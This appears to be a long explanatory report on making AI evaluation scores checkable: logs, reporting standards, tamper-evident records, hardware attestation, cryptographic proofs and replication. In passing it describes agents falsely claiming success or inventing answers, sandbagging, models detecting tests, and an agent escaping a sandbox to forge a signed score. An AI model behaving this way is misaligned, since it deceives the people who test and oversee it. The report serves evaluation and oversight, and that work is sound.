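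Exploration can also produce false alarms, because a team that compares a model's behaviour across hundreds of kinds of prompt will probably find a worrying difference somewhere by chance. The team can check whether the difference is real by registering the suspected effect and testing for it again on fresh prompts. If a report labels its exploratory results, readers can tell which results have passed this test.

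Neither remedy works if the developer can run tests outside the system. The developer could try the 200 tasks privately, learn that the model scores near the limit, and only then register a plan with a smaller token budget. An outside body that holds the tasks and starts the runs itself could prevent this. For tests on a developer's own computers, outsiders would need a record of what ran there, kept so that the developer can't delete parts of it.

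## What records let someone else check a score?

A register of runs shows outsiders how often a developer tested a model. To check one of the scores, they also need to know what happened in each attempt, which settings were used, and how the testers calculated the score from the attempts. Testers can keep this information in three layers. The raw log contains the transcript of every attempt and the grader's verdict on it. The run manifest identifies the model snapshot, code, tasks and settings, partly by their hashes. The public report gives the score and the testers' conclusion.

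Suppose the harness in the invented 200-task test has too short a time limit. The three layers might then contain the following:

| Layer | Sample contents |
|---|---|
| Raw log, attempt 137 of 200 | Every prompt, model output, command and system reply, with times; last command opened the folder that holds the flag; no flag submitted; stopped by the 60-minute limit; 3.1 million tokens used; verdict: fail |
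| Run manifest | Run 3, final test (runs 1 and 2 were debugging runs on five other tasks); snapshot of March 2 and hash of its weights; hashes of the harness, its packages, the tasks and the answer key; refusal training removed; one attempt per task, with at most 10 million tokens and 60 minutes; 200 attempts started, 200 graded, none left out |
| Public report | The model solved 39 of 200 tasks (19.5%, standard error 2.8 points), one fewer than the threshold set before the run. Twelve attempts reached the time limit. |

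A reader with only the report can see that one more success among the twelve interrupted attempts would have changed the decision. With the manifest, another tester could repeat the run with a longer limit. Only the raw log shows that the model was about to get the flag when the harness stopped attempt 137. An auditor can also check these records against each other, for example by counting the passes in the raw log or comparing the answer key with its hash in the manifest.

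A rerun can't replace the raw log, because models don't produce exactly the same outputs each time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. One cause is how providers batch requests. If a second run of the invented test gave 45 successes, nobody could tell from the two totals whether the difference came from a fault in the first run or from chance.

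### How software records a run

Testers can use Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI created, instead of building their own logging. It runs evaluations and writes a log file for each one. METR moved its time horizon tests to Inspect from an older framework, and OpenAI commends METR for reporting the change and retesting models under the new set-up.

An Inspect log begins with the task and its version, the model and its settings, the exact version of the code, and whether the whole run finished, failed or stopped early. For each attempt, it then stores the task, the expected answer, the exchange between the model and its tools, the number of tokens, any errors and the score. If a time or token limit ended an attempt, Inspect records which one, so interrupted attempts are easy to find. Testers can read the log step by step in a viewer, or apply a corrected grader to the saved attempts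 without running the model again.

An Inspect log serves as the raw log and contains much of the manifest. It records the model name the tester requested, but that doesn't prove which weights the provider's servers used. The log is also an ordinary file, so anyone with write access can change it.

Different evaluation frameworks store results in different formats, and many results appear only in a company's blog post or a chart. This makes it hard to compare scores or trace them to the attempts that produced them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, created a common format called Every Eval Ever. Each record contains the model, benchmark, settings and score, along with who ran the test and their relationship to the developer. An additional file can hold the results for individual tasks. The project also provides programs that convert logs from Inspect and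 other frameworks into this format.

A common format lets researchers collect many scores for the same model and look for outliers. Empty fields also make omissions easier to spot. But converting a score to the new format won't recover a token budget that the developer didn't publish.

### What the main guidance requires

Several organisations have proposed what evaluators should record or report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The International Network's document covers automated tests by third-party evaluators. AISI announced it in July 2026 as the Network's first guide of this kind, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. OpenAI's playbook from May 2026 sets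 out what third-party reports should contain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is for evaluators of every kind.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, has also drafted voluntary guidance on how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. In early December, the news page of NIST's AI centre listed no final version. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators report standard errors or confidence intervals and qualify their claims. The International Network based much of its own guide on the draft, and refers readers to it for more detail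 on evaluation code and settings.

The other four compare as follows:

| Item | McCaslin and colleagues | International Network | OpenAI | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Threat model, and results that would rule a danger in or out | Objective and the ability to be measured | Type of claim under test | Intent and context of use |
| Model | Exact version and active safeguards | Version, provider and safeguards | Model, tools, harness and safeguards | Version, settings and prompts |
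| Elicitation | Techniques used | Every setting tried, including discarded ones | Methods, tokens, retries, time and cost | Settings that could affect the result |
| Grading | Scoring method, quality control, agreement between graders | Scoring settings, checks against human graders | How confirmed distortions affected the score | Code, instructions or prompt used for grading |
| Uncertainty | Yes, with number of runs | Yes | Not among its listed items | Yes, for almost all evaluations |
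| Evaluator's ties to the developer | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Raw logs | One example task and response | Keep all of them | Not required in reports | Not required |

All four call for telling readers why the testers ran the test, what they tested and which settings they used. Only the International Network explicitly tells evaluators to keep full logs. It asks for separate logs for the tested model and any language model that graded it, with each run labeled as debugging, development or final scoring. It doesn't tell evaluators to publish these logs or give them to an auditor. Its guide also formally excludes tests of AI agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. So none of the four strictly requires a raw log for a test like the invented one, in which an agent attempts 200 hacking tasks.

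The STREAM checklist is the most demanding about conclusions. Under it, developers report what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, whether they preregistered this, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among staff. A report with these details would have met Stein-Perlman's objection that OpenAI never stated which biology scores would have changed its view of o3. For its o3 report, OpenAI had also turned a multiple-choice biology benchmark into open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues say that such changes can make a test more useful, but that outsiders can follow them only if the developer documents them.

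A developer could fill in every item on the STREAM checklist for a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that even a very detailed report may not let others repeat a test if the model version, harness or tasks are private.

OpenAI's playbook covers budgets and distortions in more detail than the others. For example, it recommends reporting how many attempts were spoiled by refusals. However, its list of what future standards should require omits statistical uncertainty. Readers need that to tell whether a small difference between two models is due to chance.

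Keeping all these records takes time, and the International Network does not say which ones an evaluator with little money should prioritise. For the invented test, the transcripts and saved outputs would be the best choice, because staff cannot recover an attempt that nobody saved, while they can reconstruct a missing description of the grader from its code.

### Rechecking scores from saved records

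Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, used saved records to check whether recorded passes deserved to be believed. Their study, from October, covered five AI models on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and five on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, some of them the same models. They applied four checks to each pass:

| Check | What it needs | Failures among 84 passes, Agents' Last Exam | Failures among 180 passes, Terminal-Bench |
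|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's grader confirms the pass when run again | Saved output and grading code | 34 | 24 |
| The model worked out the answer, rather than copying or inventing it | Transcript and expected answer | 31 | 19 |
| The model made no serious false claim of success | Transcript and regraded result | 7 | 12 |
| Five runs of the task give the same level of result | Access to the model | 20 | 68 |

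Some passes failed more than one check. Only 19 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam (22.6%) and 76 of the 180 on Terminal-Bench (42.2%) satisfied all four checks.

Language models helped classify the evidence by a majority of three votes, but every decision followed fixed rules. The first and last checks, which rely least on a model's judgement, were enough on their own to reject 50 of the 84 passes and 90 of the 180. For two of the models on Agents' Last Exam, researchers also read the transcripts behind all 63 verdicts that an answer was unearned, and agreed with every one.

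The check for unearned answers usually misses an invented answer if the model puts it into a script and runs the script. Sediqin and colleagues tested this by inserting correct answers into runs that had passed the check. The check caught 36 of 38 when the answer simply appeared in the output, but only 2 of 45 when a program in the transcript had written it.

The low survival rates don't mean that most of the benchmark scores were wrong. Some passes were rejected only because nobody could rerun the task's grader offline, and excluding those passes raises the survival rate on Agents' Last Exam to 25.7%. The stability check is also much stricter than an average score requires. Suppose again that the invented model always solves 24 tasks and has an even chance on 40 others. A typical run has 44 passes, 20 of them on the uncertain tasks. Each of those 20 tasks has a one-in-16 chance of being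 passed four more times in a row, so the check would reject about 19 of the 44 passes, even though the run's score of 22% is exactly the model's average success rate.

In the study, repeated runs on Agents' Last Exam also hardly changed the models' average scores, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Repeating runs is itself a noisy check. Claude Sonnet 4.6's level of result changed on 25% of tasks in one set of repeated runs on 87 tasks, but on 46% in a separate set on 50 of the same tasks.

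Whether instability matters depends on the claim. One failure in five runs is a serious problem for a developer's claim that a model reliably refuses attacks, but one genuine success is enough to show that a model can carry out an attack. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommended that NIST treat reliability as a separate evaluation objective, which would make this difference clearer. A pass that the benchmark's own grader no longer confirms is more troubling, because it casts doubt on the score whatever the claim.

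### Reading more transcripts than people can

If every attempt in the invented test used its full budget of 10 million tokens, the raw log would contain 2 billion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100,000 hours to finish it.

Docent, a tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce, uses language models to search large collections of transcripts. A user can describe a behaviour in ordinary words, such as an agent giving up because a tool is broken, and Docent finds attempts that seem to match and points to the relevant passages. It can also group similar attempts, which helps reviewers notice problems they hadn't thought to look for.

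Such searches work best for choosing which transcripts a person should read. Suppose four of the 200 attempts failed because of a broken tool, and the search finds 90% of real cases but also flags 5% of the other attempts. It would flag about 13 attempts, of which three or four would be real. A person can read 13 transcripts carefully. A team that accepted every flag without checking would count about three times as many broken-tool failures as there were.

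Some behaviours, such as an agent falsely reporting success, are much harder for a language model to detect. In earlier research cited by Sediqin and colleagues, language models compared a false report with a true one, and even the best set-up ranked them correctly no more than 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models tended to accept confident language as true. To avoid this problem, Sediqin and colleagues compared the agents' claims with the regraded result, which a tester can do only with the saved output.

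### Who should see the records

Storage costs little, so the main objections to sharing raw logs are about what they contain. The log of a successful attempt at a hacking task may contain a working attack, and a transcript of a jailbreak shows others how to repeat it. Logs also contain the tasks and often the expected answers, so publishing them could contaminate the test for future models. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because a competitor could learn from a model's reasoning or train its own model on the transcripts.

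These risks come from different people. The developer already has the model, so showing it a transcript of the model's reasoning reveals no trade secrets, but it should not see the tasks in an evaluator's private holdout set. A government institute might safely receive both, while the public should get neither. Testers therefore have to decide who may see each kind of record, rather than rank people on a single scale of trust.

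ISED recommends as much openness as possible by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers who need to fix a weakness. If the tasks are too dangerous to publish, evaluators can still explain how they created and validated them, and perhaps include invented examples. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in their report.

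OpenAI gives some evaluators access that the public doesn't have. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have had access to its models' reasoning in evaluations where they needed it to look for deception, sandbagging or awareness of being tested. Apollo used this access to find that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested.

Under tiered access, the public has to trust the third party that sees the logs instead of trusting the developer. The strength of that party's statement depends on what it checked. "We ran the grader again on all 200 saved outputs and got the same 39 passes" is strong evidence for the count. "We reviewed the evaluation and found it sound" could mean that someone read the draft report. Reviewers also need enough time and staff, because a team with two days can make little use of 2 billion tokens of logs.

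Even so, tiered access is better than publishing everything or publishing only summaries. If developers had to publish everything, they would have a good reason to record less, and some tests would be too dangerous to run. Outsiders who saw only summaries could not find problems like the interrupted attempts in the invented test. A sensible arrangement would be for developers to publish the report and most of the manifest, and give at least one outside body the full logs.

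### Logs that reveal tampering

An auditor who receives the logs months later has to know that nobody changed them in the meantime. An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or delete old ones. A common way to detect violations is to link the entries in a chain of hashes. For each new entry e, the logging program computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. If someone later changes the verdict on attempt 137 from fail to pass, its hash changes, and so do all the hashes after it, up to h₂₀₀. The program can also sign the hashes with a secret key, which shows that whoever holds the key vouched for them.

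A developer that holds the key could still alter an entry, recompute the whole chain and sign it again. To prevent this, it has to send the latest hash to an outside body regularly. The hash reveals nothing useful about the transcripts, but once the outside body has it, the developer can no longer rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. If the developer sends a hash every hour, it has at most an hour to make changes without being detected. The developer should also register each run before starting it, because otherwise it could leave out a whole run without breaking any chain.

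Hashes can also make tiered access easier. In a hash tree, the program hashes each transcript, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until one is left. With 200 transcripts, a reviewer who has that final hash needs only eight others to confirm that a particular transcript belongs to the tree. The developer could let the reviewer choose 20 transcripts to read and prove that they are the originals without revealing the other 180.

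Signatures and hash chains don't guarantee that the entries are true. If the harness requests one snapshot and the server supplies another, the log will contain the wrong name under a valid signature. If the harness records a crash as a failed attempt, the chain will preserve that mistake. An agent that takes over the machine running the logging program could feed it false entries from the start. Hash chains also can't recover conversations that were never logged, such as those missing because a setting turned off logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

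Testers can catch some false entries by comparing records from separate systems. The company that runs the model keeps its own count of the tokens it processes. If the harness logged 600 million tokens for a snapshot and the server counted 900 million, someone may have run tests that are missing from the log. This works best when different organisations control the two systems. When a developer tests its own model on its own servers, it controls both, and outsiders would need evidence from the hardware about which model and code produced the log.

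## What can cryptographic attestation prove?

Cryptographic attestation is signed evidence that particular code ran on particular inputs. Outsiders can verify it without having watched the test, and it is harder to forge than a developer's own logs. The processor that ran the test can produce this evidence, and a mathematical proof about the computation can serve a similar purpose.

### How a processor vouches for its software

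A signer uses a secret key to create a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that message. Some processors contain a secret key that even the computer's owner cannot extract, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key.

These processors can also run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the computer's operating system can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash, called the measurement, of the code and configuration loaded into it. On request, the chip signs a report containing the measurement and a random number from the person who asked. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the random number prevents anyone from passing off an old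 report as a new one.

A measurement identifies a program only when someone compares it with the hash of a known program. An auditor can compute that hash by building the program from its public source code. If the hash matches the measurement, the enclave started with that program. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how providers can also keep the signed reports in public logs, so that auditors can later check what ran on a given day.

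### A test that neither side can see in full

Developers hesitate to give outsiders their models' weights, and evaluators don't want to hand over their private tasks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' privacy gets too little attention, even though their independence and results are harder to trust without it. An enclave can run the test on the model without revealing either party's secrets to the other.

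*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for this. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the tasks. An enclave then starts from published software and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the enclave's public key. The developer checks this report and encrypts the model so that only that enclave can decrypt it. The auditor does the same with the test code and tasks.

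The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area within it, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the program that requests the signature. Only a single overall score comes out. The chip signs a statement tying the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks, and the enclave sends the signed statement to a public log.

| Item | Who supplies it | Who can read it | What the public gets |
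|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave software | Published in advance | Everyone | The software and its measurement |
| Model weights | Developer | Developer | A hash |
| Test code and tasks | Auditor | Auditor and regulator | A hash |
| Answers to single tasks | The model, during the test | Nobody outside the enclave | Nothing |
| Score | Enclave | Everyone | The score and a signed statement |

A member of the public can rebuild the enclave software, compare its measurement with the one in the report and check the signature. This confirms that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on a test with a certain hash. It doesn't show whether the test was any good, so the public depends on the regulator, who has seen the test, to judge that.

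Schnabl and colleagues write that the signature ties the hashes to the score, but their pseudocode passes only the hashes to the signing function. A working system would have to sign the score too, because otherwise somebody could attach a different score to a valid signature.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (whether the model produces toxic text). They also ran the model on a similar processor without an enclave and, in a less compressed form, on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for language models.

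| | Enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the running time, but most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU. The enclave took about 48 times as long as a GPU (5.80/0.12). The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, which is for the processor without an enclave. At its measured speed, the enclave would need 34 years to generate 2 billion tokens, the full budget of the hypothetical 200-task test.

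Newer GPUs also have enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that these could reduce the overhead to about five times. The largest models need several GPUs, but when they wrote in mid-2025, a GPU enclave could not span more than one.

The lower MMLU score is a bigger concern for safety testing than the price. The team compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into the enclave's memory, and attributes the 7.5-point gap mainly to this compression and a shorter input limit. If the hypothetical hacking model lost the same proportion of its ability, it would score about 19% instead of its true 22%. That score would be below the threshold for extra safeguards, but its signature would still be valid.

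When the tested model is a compressed version of the full one, the protocol has an optional step in which an enclave does the compression and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. Outsiders then know that the tested model came from the full one, but they still need another way to find out how much ability the compression removed.

### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. Here the statement is that a model with specific weights produced a certain output from a given input. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to those weights without disclosing them.

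Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are big tables of numbers. Suppose a developer says that multiplying A by B gives C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

This only requires multiplying matrices by lists, which takes much less computation than multiplying two matrices. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime number p and any entry of C is wrong, the two sides agree with a probability of at most 1/p, which is less than one in 2 billion for a prime just above 2 billion. Real proof systems apply more elaborate checks of this kind to every step of the model and hide the numbers involved. They derive the random values from a hash of the developer's earlier messages, so the developer can't pick convenient ones and anyone can check the proof later.

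South, Camuto and colleagues proposed using such proofs for evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (2024). A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. Schnabl and colleagues rejected this approach in 2025 because it was orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. In measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a 2024 system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. That paper proposes a check that needs far less computation. It samples a path through the network and takes 12 milliseconds to verify, but it exposes the weights along the path.

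Researchers have since applied proofs to much larger models. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports the main figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One H100 GPU handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment serves roughly 16 million requests.

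At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about 9 seconds of GPU time. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Even so, proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a 1,024-token text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check whether the provider chose randomly among likely tokens, as it should have, or detect whether someone cut the reply short.

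Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token, the random choices and where the reply ends. On one GPU, it proved a 4,096-token reply from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds for about 6 cents. But Sable leaks information about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Covering the 2 billion tokens of the invented test would take more than 120,000 proofs, even if each covered 16,384 tokens, the longest length measured for Sable. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

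Both systems also prove results for a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. GPUs usually calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change with the order of the additions. A proof requires a single exact result, so FlashProve and Sable convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the conversion lowered scores on standard tests by up to 1.7 points. As with the compressed model in the enclave, a lower score makes the released model look safer than it is, unless the developer releases the converted version.

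*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by accepting small rounding differences and checking only a random sample of the computation. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response without failing the check. That may be enough to catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model, but it may miss a changed evaluation result, because one wrong token in a submitted flag turns a success into a failure. Lowering the tolerated share of replaced tokens to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. So far the method has been practical only for small models. Proving a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

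### Choosing between an enclave and a proof

| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a checker has to trust | The chip maker and its hardware | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking program | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking program |
| Model in the trial | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
| Overhead over normal GPU use | About 48 times the cost | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the GPU time |
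| Longest text | 8,192 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What stays secret | Model and test | Model | Nothing for certain |
| What it covers | Model, test code, tasks and score | The model's answers | The model's answers |

The two methods differ less in overhead than in how much that overhead could shrink. An enclave runs the ordinary program, so its overhead should shrink a great deal on suitable GPUs, whereas a proof adds a large amount of arithmetic to every token on any hardware.

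The enclave also covers more of an evaluation than a proof does. A proof from FlashProve or Sable covers one answer to one prompt, so somebody still has to confirm that the prompt came from the test and that the grader marked the answer correctly. Anyone can do that for a public benchmark, but if the tasks are private, the evaluator would have to check the proofs and publish a conclusion that readers have to take on trust.

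Proofs require less trust, because a developer can't produce a false proof even if it owns the hardware and has unlimited physical access to it. But the program that checks the proofs could contain a mistake. Anthropic's team wrote the security guarantees as machine-checked proofs and built a second, slower checking program to compare with the fast one. Pogorelec notes that the team still doesn't promise that the technical paper, the machine-checked protocol and the working code all agree.

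For now, an enclave is more realistic for a long private test, and a proof is better for confirming a few important answers to people who don't trust the chip maker.

### Tying the released model to the tested one

An evaluator usually can't tell whether the model it tested is the one that customers get, a problem AISI had with GPT-5.5. If the signed test result contains a hash of the weights, the developer can load the released model into an enclave too, one that starts only if the hashes match.

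Schnabl and colleagues include this step in their protocol. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the response and the earlier test score, so a customer can confirm that the tested model produced the answer. FlashProve can do the same with the developer's commitment. Constantin reports that Anthropic also expects regulators might use it to check that a provider's chips are running approved models.

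Proving every answer would take far too much computation for a popular service, but proving a sample may be enough. Suppose a company secretly uses another model for 1% of its answers. If an auditor picks 300 answers at random after customers have received them and demands a proof for each, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in a thousand would add 7 to 9% to the company's GPU time. The company would have to serve the whole-number version of the model, because otherwise honest answers would sometimes fail the check.

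Any later training changes the model's hash, so the attestation no longer links the test result to the current model. The new hash doesn't show whether the training made a harmless correction or made the model much better at hacking. After each update, the developer has to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applies.

A version tested without refusal training cannot match the released model, because refusal training changes the weights. An enclave could carry out the refusal training and sign a statement linking the versions before and after it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that their preparation step could cover such further training, but for a frontier model this would take a great deal of sealed hardware.

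Models with identical weights can also behave differently. A company can change the system prompt (the standing instructions it puts before each conversation) or the filters around the model without changing the hash of the weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses an example from the system card for Claude Fable, published on June 9. A classifier would detect when someone used the model to develop frontier language models, and the company would then silently degrade the model's behaviour. If a test of AI research skills triggered a classifier like this, the score would be too low even though the weights were correct. Similarly, when Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off on its contractor platforms, a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong.

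Developers can address this by committing to more than the weights. Song's design also fixes the number format, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. A developer using an enclave can put the filters inside it, so that they become part of the measurement. Every routine change to a prompt or filter then breaks the match. This is inconvenient for a company that changes them often, but an evaluator of safeguards needs to know about these changes.

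### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation for the invented test would establish that the score of 39 out of 200 came from running specific code on a specific model and set of tasks, each identified by its hash. The chip would still sign the score if the code's time limit were too short or the tasks had leaked into the training data.

The design in *Attestable Audits* gives partial protection against undisclosed runs. Each enclave starts with empty memory, so it has no record of how many came before it. But the auditor has to encrypt the tasks for every new enclave, so the developer can't secretly repeat a private test. An auditor that colludes with the developer could still leave runs out of the log. The operator could also switch off the machine during a run that was going badly, since the paper's threat model excludes attacks that only stop the service.

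Because only the overall score leaves the enclave, nobody can check the transcripts for broken tools, cheating or signs that the model recognised the test. It would be sensible for the enclave to encrypt the transcripts so that only an agreed reviewer can read them, and to include the transcripts' hash in the signed statement.

The hardware can fail too. Schnabl and colleagues cite BadRAM, Heckler and CipherLeaks, three published attacks on enclaves. The signed report identifies the firmware and software, so checkers can refuse reports from versions with known weaknesses, but this doesn't help against unpublished attacks. Users also depend on the chip maker to keep its keys safe and to design the hardware honestly. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the security hardware and ran the data centre. A test could run on enclaves from several makers, so that each reader can choose which maker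 to trust, but a break in any of the enclaves would expose the model and the tasks.

Agents are harder to attest than models that only answer questions. The measurement describes the software the enclave started with. An agent that broke out of the sandbox could alter the program in memory without changing the measurement, so the chip could produce a valid signature for a false score.

Many agents also use websites, target computers and other services outside the enclave. A signed log can record what a service sent back, but not whether the response was true or the service was working properly. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee the truth of such outside information. For capture-the-flag tasks, testers could put the target computers in separate enclaves and attest those too, but they can't do this for tests that need the live internet.

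### Use so far

The published trials were demonstrations, and none informed a decision to release a model. FlashProve's developers present it as intermediate progress, and Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there were no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab. *Attestable Audits* used a small open model and ordinary benchmarks rather than a frontier model and a dangerous-capability test.

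Companies have shown more interest in using enclaves to protect their customers' privacy. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a service in which only checked code inside sealed hardware can read a customer's prompt, and Anthropic has published a white paper on similar technology. Signed reports reassure those customers by identifying the software that handles their prompts. If developers included hashes of the weights and safeguards in these reports, evaluators could use the same hardware to check whether the released system still matches the one they tested.

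## What does independent replication add?

A signed score shows which code produced it, but not whether that code cut attempts off too early. Another team that repeats the test might notice the problem. But "replication" covers several kinds of check, and each misses errors that another would find.

### Four ways to check a score

Outsiders can rerun the developer's code on the same snapshot. They can rebuild the test from its written description, with their own harness and grader. They can test the same claim by a different method, for example with new hacking tasks. Or they can review the developer's evidence without running anything.

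The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, sorts outside assessments by purpose. A "confirmation" assessment examines the developer's own assessment, so it covers reruns, rebuilds and reviews. In a "robustness" assessment, outsiders choose their own methods. In "supplementation", outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff for its internal tests, which doesn't check a result.

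| Check | Forum's term | Errors it can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the same code | Confirmation | A lucky or hand-picked run, an altered result, a crash | Bugs in the code, faulty tasks, contamination |
| Rebuild from the description | Confirmation | Bugs in the harness or grader, settings missing from the report | Faults in the design or in shared tasks |
| New method | Robustness | Weak elicitation, leaked tasks, a test that measures the wrong thing | Small errors, because the two scores are rarely comparable |
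| Review without new runs | Confirmation | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, a badly chosen test | Faults that left no trace in the documents |

In the invented test, a rerun would keep the 60-minute limit, which stops some attempts that would have succeeded, so the expected score would still be 19.8%. A team that rebuilt the test would find the fault only if it chose a longer limit, and it might copy the 60 minutes from a careful description of the original test. A reviewer could read in the public report that twelve attempts reached the limit, and question it without running anything.

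### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each ran the same public benchmarks on Llama-3.1 405B, an open model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by more than 5 percentage points, although all three gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step.

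The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the answer from the model's text and in how long they let the model reason. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% and the UK's 94.8%. Working alone, Singapore might never have questioned its original score, because 89.9% was plausible. But the institutes needed the logs to find out who had made the mistake, since they could not tell from the three scores.

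The remaining gap between the US and the UK is about twice its standard error, so it may be real. The US and Singapore used the same eight worked examples, which might explain why their scores are closer to each other.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the scores ranged from 73.3 in the UK to 82.7 in the US. The gap arose because the US team had spent more time on its prompts and let the model reason before answering, not because of a bug. If the UK team had been checking a US claim, it might have concluded that the score was inflated, when its own elicitation was weaker.

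### When do two scores disagree?

Suppose the hypothetical developer reports that its model solved 38 of 200 tasks (19%), and an outside evaluator with 200 fresh tasks reports 50 (25%). The scores are on opposite sides of the 20% threshold. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200) ≈ 0.041

The 6-point gap is therefore only 1.45 standard errors, below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. Two tests of an unchanged model would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. If the model's true rate is 22%, two faultless tests would lead to opposite release decisions about a third of the time (2 × 0.22 × 0.78).

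A difference that isn't significant doesn't show that the two scores agree, either. If the two set-ups really had success rates of 19% and 25%, tests of this size would reveal it only about 30% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each side needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.75)/0.06² ≈ 740 tasks

where 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%.

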